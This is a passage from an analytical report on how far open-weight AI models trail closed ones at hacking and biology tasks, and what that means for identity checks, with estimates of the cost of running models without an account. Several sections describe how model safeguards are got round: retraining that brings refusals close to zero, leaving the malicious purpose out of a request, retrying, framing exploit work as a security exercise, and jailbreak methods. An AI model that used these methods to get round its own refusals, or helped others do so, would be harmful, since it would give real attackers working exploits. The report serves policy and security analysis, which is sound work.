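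In December, AISI reported the closest match so far in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did about as well on three new ranges as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and AISI said the gap had "broadly held". In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) puts the lag at about four and a half months. On a small company network with antivirus software on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten runs and Mythos 5 never did, though their average progress was similar. Neither completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, in 12 attempts each.

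Ten runs per model are too few to tell which is better. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will match or beat one that succeeds 40% of the time in about 22% of ten-run comparisons. AISI acknowledges it can't rule out modest differences, and it didn't test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. The evidence shows that an open-weight model has roughly caught up with June's best closed models at attacking simulated networks, but not that it has caught up at hacking in general.

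### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
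| AISI, December 2026 | New simulated attacks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| 17-benchmark comparison, 2026 | Eight private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The last two rows come from a comparison of general abilities such as mathematics, science and programming. Each gap is the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold on a benchmark and an open-weight model crossing it too. Thresholds were usually set every 5 percentage points, which gave about 110 gaps.

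Anyone can read the questions on a public benchmark, so a developer may train on them by accident or practise on similar ones until the score goes up. Either would make a model look better than it is at new tasks, and the difference between the two rows suggests that open-weight developers do more of this than closed ones. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, praised Kimi K3's scores on the usual benchmarks but also noted some brittleness. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, the closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while the open-weight ones struggled even with those.

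The private tests are also biased, in ways that would exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through other companies' servers, and faults in those set-ups can lower the scores. Some private benchmarks have leaked to closed developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to material from one mathematics test. The estimate of 8–10 months is therefore probably too high for the tasks tested, but it may still be more accurate for unfamiliar work than a figure from public benchmarks.

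In the same comparison, the gap had been widening since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking. The two trends can both be real because they concern different abilities and dates.

Open-weight models tend to lag further behind on long tasks than on short ones because small weaknesses add up. Suppose two models attempt a 32-step attack and can't recover from a mistake. One that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the attack 52% of the time, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it 19% of the time. The two would score almost the same on a test of single steps. AISI still treats its range results as weaker evidence than its short-task results, because it has far fewer ranges.

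Token limits matter for similar reasons. AISI stopped each run of "The Last Ones" after 100 million tokens, and a wordy model may run out before it reaches the limit of its ability. An attacker who can afford more tokens could let it continue. On the short tasks, the limit doesn't seem to have affected the comparison. When AISI raised it to 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, the same closed models were still the closest matches.

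AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. A determined attacker could give a downloaded model better tools or train it further.

Safeguards distort the comparison in the other direction. UK AISI / CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer gets a version that blocks many hacking requests, so closed models give that customer a smaller practical advantage than the tests found. A customer in a trusted-access programme with lighter safeguards gets a version closer to the one tested. The measured lag is therefore a better guide to the value of checking who enters such a programme than of checking every customer.

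Raschka points out that closed labs may have reached a given score earlier with an unreleased model, in which case the real lag is longer than the gap between release dates. That extra lag may shorten the useful life of an identity check, and does not extend it. If open-weight developers are seven months behind a lab's internal model, and the lab releases it after three months, a check introduced at release has only four months before an open-weight model catches up. The exception is when open-weight developers need to learn from the released model, for example by distillation, because a delay in release then delays them too.

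Some of the lag may be deliberate. ChinaTechNews reported in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) that Moonshot had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models remain ahead, so in that sense it kept to its aim, but AISI's December result shows how much hacking ability survived the removal. Much of that ability may come from ordinary programming skill. The next open-weight developer may not show the same restraint.

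### What a few months amount to

A lag in months measures how long ago closed models reached the open-weight model's level, but not how much they have improved since. When progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap, for example, corresponds to 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

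On CAISI's scale for hacking ability, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.) If the best closed models gain 100 points a month, an open-weight model four months behind has a tenth of their odds on any task. If they gain only 50 points a month, the same lag leaves it with almost a third of their odds.

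The effect on r, the open-weight model's success relative to the closed one, depends on how hard the task is. The table shows r for three tasks at one-tenth of the odds.

| Closed model's success rate | Open-weight model's success rate | Relative success (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 91% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 0.11 |

The same lag therefore supports critics of identity checks if the misuse is as easy as the first task, but supports defenders of the checks if it is as hard as the other two.

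Tests on Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security controls and no human defenders, are an extreme example of how much a lag of a few months can matter to an attacker. AISI planted no route into the network. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the leading closed models in July, had failed every time, as did Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights.

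A long lag can also mean a small difference in ability if closed models have barely improved in the meantime. Even a large difference may not matter if open models are already capable enough for a harmful task. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, even though it trailed the closed frontier by 11 points on Epoch AI's hacking index.

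### How long a check can keep a capability scarce

When a company puts an identity check on a new closed model, the people it turns away must wait for an equally good open-weight model, unless another company offers the same ability without a check. On the estimates above, the wait is about two to six months for general ability and four to seven for hacking. It may be eight months or more for work that differs from the usual tests.

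That proviso may fail first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Within weeks, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as good. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in two runs out of ten, compared with three for Mythos Preview. For people who could get GPT-5.5 and work round its safeguards, Anthropic's restriction delayed access to similar capabilities by a few weeks. For those limited to open-weight models, Fasano and colleagues estimate a delay of about five months. Participants in Project Glasswing used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

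In the previous section's example, where 90% of the people refused switch to an open-weight model, refusal prevented 43.8 units of harm per 100 attempts with r at 0.3 and 11.4 with r at 0.9. Suppose a better open-weight model raises r from the first value to the second. If the company keeps the check on the same model for a year and attempts come at a steady rate, the average depends on when the better model arrives:

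| Lag | Average harm prevented per 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 16.8 |
| 4 months | 22.2 |
| 7 months | 30.3 |
| 9 months | 35.7 |

A company can slow this decline by moving the check to each new model as it comes out, but the check then limits access only to the capabilities the new model adds. A network that Mythos 5 could break into in June is now exposed to anyone who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a check on a newer Claude model doesn't protect it.

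The lag is also too irregular to predict reliably when open-weight models will gain a given skill. According to Faisal, AISI expects them to match today's best closed models during 2027. GPT-6 Astra had the skill needed to solve Zero Energy by the autumn of 2026. If AISI's range of 4–7 months holds for that skill, an open-weight model should acquire it in the first half of 2027. But one unusually strong release could do so months earlier, and a company would find out only by testing the new model on the misuse its identity check is meant to prevent.

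## When an older or weaker model is enough to do harm

A lag of a few months matters a great deal for some kinds of misuse and hardly at all for others. A scammer who wants convincing emails in Korean needs a model that writes good Korean, and a model that can also find flaws in a web browser won't improve the emails. An attacker looking for browser flaws needs the better model, because the browser's developers are looking for them too and will fix whatever they find first.

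Email fraud is a fixed-threshold harm, meaning the level of ability it requires does not rise. Once an open-weight model reaches that level, keeping people from using better closed models prevents little fraud. Attacking a browser through unknown flaws is a race harm, in which the attacker has to stay ahead of the defenders. Each month that a check keeps a new ability from attackers gives defenders another month to find and fix flaws.

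The same delay can therefore have very different effects. Suppose attackers with access to a new closed model would initially do 10 units of harm a month. An identity check keeps all of them out, but five months later an equally good open-weight model appears and they all use that instead. The table shows the total harm over two years, assuming each month's harm is proportional to the weaknesses defenders have not yet fixed. The numbers are illustrative.

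| Share of remaining weaknesses fixed each month | Harm without the check | Harm with the check | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 190 | 21% |
| 5% | 141.6 | 96.4 | 32% |
| 20% | 49.8 | 16.1 | 68% |

The top row shows a fixed-threshold harm, where the check prevents five months of harm and nothing after that. In the bottom row, two-thirds of the weaknesses are gone by the time the attackers arrive. Defenders get that benefit only if they have the better model and act on what it finds. Programmers also introduce flaws as they write new code, so the real benefit would be smaller than the bottom row suggests.

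### Intrusions that no longer need the best model

Breaking into a poorly defended network is becoming a fixed-threshold harm. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs of "The Last Ones", and UK AISI / CAISI concluded from this that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The strongest closed models succeeded far more often, but an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 attempts at a 10% success rate for a 90% chance of at least one success, and two attempts at the best closed model's rate of 70%.

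Whether the extra attempts matter depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might manage that many on a private copy of some software, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live system. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route for the attacker. A well-run bank is a much harder target, and the better model keeps more of its advantage there.

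In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any single difficult task. Saxe thinks a private model that helps with many ordinary tasks could change that economy by letting a few people manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. If this prediction is right, an identity check on the most capable closed model protects against only the minority of attacks that need such a model.

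### Racing to use a flaw before the fix arrives

The lag gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time" for flaws that nobody has found yet. Once defenders publish a fix, they have much less time, because the fix shows attackers where the flaw was and everyone who has not installed it is still exposed. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in September 2026 attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code, one day after the flaw was disclosed.

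Turning a security patch into an attack used to take scarce expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches and eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build exploits, though fewer, when the company switched off their safeguards.

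In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do the same kind of work. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in the browser's source code before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, call this interval the "patch gap". They gave GLM-5.3 the then-current version of Firefox and only the information that was public when that version came out. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, the model also had a few simple tools and an opening instruction to look for fixes that had not yet shipped. It then worked without help and chose which flaws to use.

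An attack counted as a success if it produced a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. A criminal could use the same access to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

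The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since attempts with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

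The test suggests that for Firefox, a race harm is now close to a fixed-threshold one. Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, but the attacker only had to beat Mozilla's release schedule. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, so a model that needs at most two days is fast enough. Shipping fixes sooner, or keeping them private until they are ready to ship, would protect Firefox users more than keeping attackers off a faster closed model. Chrome users may still benefit from restrictions on closed models, because in July the leading ones were far better than Kimi K3 at exploiting Chrome's flaws.

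### Lambert's second thoughts after Black October

In October 2026 developers learned of a run of severe flaws in widely used software, and some people called the month "Black October". *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) lists eight incidents from about a week, including flaws in GitLab, in PHP (the language behind many websites) and in a basic component of some Linux systems. The two PHP flaws, together called PHP2Shell, each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. *PHP2Shell* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that news of them leaked before the fixes were ready.

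Attackers used some of these flaws. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had struck targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Other attackers broke into the GitLab server of Alpine Linux, an operating system project, through a flaw that let them run code without logging in, according to Arghire (2026), in *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux*.

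A few weeks earlier Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and that there was little sign of new damage more than a month after its weights became public. Lambert expected such a release to cause more security incidents, but by accelerating existing trouble rather than causing a sudden break. Warnings of crippled infrastructure could be tested against events, and Lambert expected them to prove wrong.

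In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits this claim after Black October and mostly stands by it, though nervously. Lambert thinks some of the April warnings went too far, such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin's remark that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. Someone using Epoch AI's Firefox exploit would still have to get victims to open a page containing it. But Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software, and gives more credit to those who predicted a period of instability.

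GLM-5.3 is an imperfect guide to what an open-weight Mythos would have done in April, because by the time GLM-5.3 arrived, defenders with access to Mythos Preview had spent months fixing what that model found. If little happened in September, the delay may be part of the reason. A quiet month is weak evidence anyway, because attackers take time to adopt a new tool and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

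October's incidents don't settle the matter in the other direction either, because it is unclear how much open-weight models had to do with them. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the timing fits. But defenders searching harder with closed models could also explain the surge in disclosures, and Lambert's best guess is that more people and resources have gone into patching. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) relays a researcher's statement that Claude broke the encryption keys of eMudhra, an Indian company that vouches for the identity of websites, with a single request. This is poor evidence, because Le Fil IA publishes machine-written summaries that no human has checked. By its account, the keys were also trivial (one was the number 4), so a much weaker model might have broken them.

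Closed and open-weight models can also contribute to the same attack. Defenders use a closed model to find a flaw and publish a fix, and an attacker then uses an open-weight model to turn the fix into an exploit. If a programme finds thousands of flaws, defenders have thousands of fixes to install, each with little time before attackers can exploit the flaw. An identity check on the closed model doesn't help them install the fixes sooner.

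### What biology evaluations show

A biological weapon made from a known pathogen is mostly a fixed-threshold harm. The procedure doesn't change from month to month, and vaccines and other defences usually take much longer to develop than the few months an identity check might delay an attacker. The value of a check therefore depends on whether open-weight models can already give a would-be attacker substantial help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model's biological capability as High if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

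OpenAI published the most thorough early test in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could make the model. They trained it until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology problems while giving it a web browser. They compared the trained model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that fell below the High level, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

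The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On four outside tests, run with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. The release therefore added a little to what people could already download.

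Even that small addition may be an overestimate, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models in the same way. But their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did. OpenAI was also assessing its own product. Its researchers warned that if each release is compared only with the last, a series of open-weight models could reach a dangerous level even though no single one added much.

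By then OpenAI was treating one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. If open-weight models trail in biology by about as much as they do in general, they would have passed that product's level around the end of 2025. However, a model that scores well on written tests doesn't necessarily make a novice competent in a laboratory. In a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 4 of 77 participants who had language models completed the core steps of a virology procedure, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet.

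With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. Among participants who stayed to the end, 80% of those with models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without. The trial suggests that a model from mid-2025 doesn't enable a novice to complete the whole procedure. It is much weaker evidence about the open-weight models of December 2026, which are much more capable than anything available during the trial.

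Evaluations of newer open-weight models mostly cover written or computer-based work. SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but didn't score whether the answers were correct. Neither result shows that a downloaded model gives a novice the practical ability to make a weapon.

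This uncertainty makes it hard to judge how much identity checks help in biology. If attackers lack written advice, checks on closed models add little, because open-weight models already supply much of it. Checks also prevent little if attackers lack laboratory skill that no model supplies. They are most useful if the newest closed models give practical help that open-weight models don't yet give, and the harm is so severe that even a few months' delay would be valuable.

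### Safeguards that come off

*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) notes that a small amount of further training or a single edit to the weights is enough to undo an open-weight model's refusal training, because the underlying abilities are still there. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to close to 0% while preserving its score on a hard science test.

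Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights that users download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, acknowledges that malicious users can remove safety features and then pass the altered model on to many others.

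An unskilled person can download a model whose safeguards somebody else has already removed, so users' lack of skill is less reassuring than it is often taken to be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the greater concern. Running the largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which is why Tse and colleagues think the risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced groups.

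Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models, so that an attacker who removes a model's refusals gains little. OpenAI used about half the usual amount of certain biology data when it trained gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that harmful knowledge may survive such filtering in open models that work with biological data, and that common techniques can recover it. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested ways to delete an ability from a finished model, but found none that would both survive an attacker's retraining and leave neighbouring skills intact.

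### How often open-weight models refuse

Attackers often don't need to remove anything. The table gives results for models as their developers released them.

| Model | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | SaferAI's offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |
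| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short hacking tasks | Refused occasionally, but a few repeat attempts got round it |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI / CAISI's hacking tests | Safeguards did not prevent attempts |
| GLM-5.3 | Fasano and colleagues' simulated misuse, using simple tricks | Safeguards failed 64–100% of the time |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's browser attacks | Refused none |

GLM-5.2's seemingly contradictory results are largely explained by how the requests were worded. Each of CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, while the exploit-development tasks did not. A person who leaves out the purpose can get help with the same kind of work. Epoch AI presented its browser attacks as a security exercise, and no company hosting GLM-5.3, including Z.ai itself, stopped it. Ament and colleagues say their actions were, apart from this framing, indistinguishable from a real attacker's.

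Closed models can be much stricter. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, found that the tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

In biology, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models on 542 prompts. Of these prompts, 398 were dangerous enough that a model should refuse to answer them for the general public. The strictest models refused nearly all of the 398, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, and the most permissive models refused fewer than 10%. SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models offer "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available.

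Many models that companies sell access to may also be lax. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the same dangerous prompts, which ranked second among 13 models. Of SecureBio's dangerous prompts, 149 concern dual-use research that SecureBio thinks models should discuss with verified researchers. An identity check could help a closed model give those researchers full answers while refusing everyone else.

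### When refusals outweigh ability

A weaker model that never refuses can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that usually refuses. Suppose a closed model would succeed at a harmful task 60% of the time, but its safeguards block 95% of attempts, so the attacker succeeds only 3% of the time. With an open-weight model that never refuses and succeeds 20% of the time, the attacker would succeed almost seven times as often.

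In the formula for the value of an identity check, the open-weight model's relative success, r, would then be about 6.7. If even half the people turned away switched to that model, the check would increase total harm, because they would be using a better tool for the purpose. This mainly applies to people who don't know how the two models compare, since well-informed attackers would already be using the open-weight model.

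The result depends on the safeguards working. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of ways that worked for many different requests to get round the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The companies can block these methods once they learn of them, but until then the stronger model may be the better choice for an attacker. In the example, the closed model is more useful than the open-weight one if more than a third of attempts get past its safeguards.

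In a trusted-access programme that removes the safeguards for approved security professionals, the same closed model would succeed 60% of the time, and r would fall to 0.33. Even if 90% of the impostors the programme turned away switched to the open-weight model, refusing them would prevent 70% of the harm they would have done with the closed model.

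## What it takes to run an open-weight model without an account

The critics' second premise, that anyone can run an open-weight model without an account, is strictly true only for people who use their own hardware. Cloud companies and nearly all hosting services require an account, and a machine that can run the strongest open-weight models at a useful speed costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

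### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the download, gives their format as MXFP4. At 4 bits (half a byte) per weight, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, partly because MXFP4 also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights.

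Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, less than 4% of its total. Most of its weights sit in 896 separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them. This design saves a great deal of arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be ready.

The processors also need working memory for the text the model is handling. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes around 20% more memory than its weights. By that estimate, Kimi K3 would need about 1.9 terabytes. The table compares the download with three types of Nvidia processor, assuming eight processors per server.

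| Processor | Memory each | Memory of eight | Does Kimi K3 fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.13 TB | No |
| B200 | 180 GB | 1.44 TB | No |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.30 TB | Yes, with 0.74 TB left over |

A person with H200s would need two servers, or a smaller copy of the model. Volunteers make such copies by storing each weight less precisely. One such copy, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, uses about 2.5 bits per weight, so it takes up roughly 0.9 terabytes and fits on eight H200s. This compression can make a model worse, so Kimi K3's test results may not hold for the smaller copy.

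### Buying the hardware

Solaiman and colleagues put the early-2025 price of an H200 at about $32,000. At that price, the 16 processors in two servers cost about $512,000. The B300 is newer and has twice the memory, so eight of them probably cost at least $256,000. Neither figure covers the rest of the server, and Epoch AI warns that servers, networking and buildings add substantially to the price of the chips. Buyers may also have to wait, because demand still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

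The owner then has to power, cool and maintain the machine, but gets a fast model that no company can monitor or switch off. The supplier will normally know who paid for a machine like this and where it went, but not what the owner does with it, so the sale gives investigators much less information than an API account would.

Someone willing to wait could avoid the expense by keeping the weights on an ordinary fast drive and loading only the ones each token needs. For Kimi K3, that is about 52 gigabytes per token. A drive that reads 7 gigabytes a second would take more than seven seconds per token, or about two hours for a 1,000-token answer. That might be acceptable for a single question, but it is far too slow for an attack that requires millions of tokens.

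### What a gaming card can run

Much smaller models run well on hardware that many people already own. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on one top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B-2507, from July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, and GPT-5 scored 69 in August 2025.

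More recent figures suggest the gap is still under a year, at least on one test. *The LLM Time Machine*, a personal website by jhammant, gives Qwen 3.6 27B, a small model from April 2026, a score of 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. GPT-5 had scored 85% eight months earlier. When compressed, Qwen takes up 14 gigabytes, less than half the memory of an RTX 5090. The real lag may be longer, because the site compares scores on a single benchmark and Epoch AI had already cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

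Ahmad Osman predicted in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026) that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, and he called the estimate conservative. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 was about level with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. If Osman is right about the date and the model he predicts also matches GLM-5.2 at hacking, a gaming card will then run a model about two years behind the closed frontier in that skill.

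Home machines are also slow. jhammant estimates that Qwen 3.6 27B writes about 22 tokens a second on a home machine. At that speed, writing the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attempt at a short hacking task would take about 32 hours. The real time would be shorter because many of those tokens are text the model reads, and it reads faster than it writes.

An open-weight model running on a gaming card is therefore a good substitute for a closed model when the harm requires only a low, fixed level of capability. A scammer can use one to write convincing emails without an account. Someone trying to break into a well-defended network with a gaming card is limited to a model far behind the best, so their r in the formula should describe that model, not Kimi K3.

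### Renting processors

A person who can't afford eight B300s can rent them. Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing* lists the B300 at $10.49 an hour, so eight cost $83.92 an hour, or about $2,000 a day. At that rate, 127 days of continuous use costs about $256,000. Eight H200s, enough for the compressed copy, cost $42.32 an hour. Prices vary between companies. In July 2026, Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* listed rates equivalent to about $28 an hour for eight H200s from Hyperbolic itself and up to about $55 from Amazon's cloud service.

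Running a model on a rented server takes some skill. The customer chooses a machine with enough memory, downloads the weights, installs a program to run them and splits the model across the processors. A competent system administrator can do this in an afternoon, and a beginner can ask a chatbot for help. The model runs as fast as it would on an owned server of the same kind.

Runpod bills by the second and asks for no commitment, but it limits how much new customers can spend. According to Runpod's *Billing overview*, accounts start with a limit of $80 an hour, just below the price of eight B300s. The limit rises automatically as an account builds up a history, and a customer in a hurry can contact support and explain what they want the machines for. Runpod presents the limit as protection against accidental bills. The compressed copy of Kimi K3 stays under it, but somebody who wants to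 run the full model on their first day has to give a reason, which need not be true.

Processors can also be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster, a large group of linked processors, to buying drugs. But Runpod advertises clusters of up to 64 processors that start within minutes. An attacker who needs one server for a day will probably find it more easily than a company that needs hundreds for a year.

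### Why a host is usually cheaper

Most people who want to use a large open-weight model can pay per token to use one that a company already hosts, so they don't need to rent a server.

AISI compared the costs when it tested models on hacking. It used the prices that developers advertise for access to their own models.

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model | How many times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
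| Simulated network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, about $46 | 1.8 |
| Simulated network attack, 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5, about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | 71 |
| Average short task | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | 2.5 |
| Average short task | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | 45 |

The short-task figures cover only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs may have differed.

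A host can charge so little because its processors serve many customers at once. Each time they read a set of weights from memory, they can use it for several customers' tokens. A person who rents a whole server pays for it even when it is idle. The $46 that one simulated attack costs with GLM-5.2 would rent eight B300s for 33 minutes, and the $1.19 it costs with DeepSeek V4-Pro would rent them for 51 seconds.

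On harder tasks, the price per attempt can mislead. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" about a seventh as often as the strongest closed model, so each run would have to cost about a seventh as much for a completion to cost the same. GLM-5.2's discount is much smaller than sevenfold. DeepSeek V4-Pro's is much larger, but the model got less far through the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

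For easier work, a user who switches from a closed model to a hosted open-weight one may get the same result at the same speed for less than half the price. These savings weaken the argument that convenience keeps people on closed models.

Some hosted models are free for a time. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes an unnamed model that appeared free of charge on 20 August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Six days later it turned out to be GLM-5.3-Flash, developed by Z.ai.

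### What hosts and rental companies ask of customers

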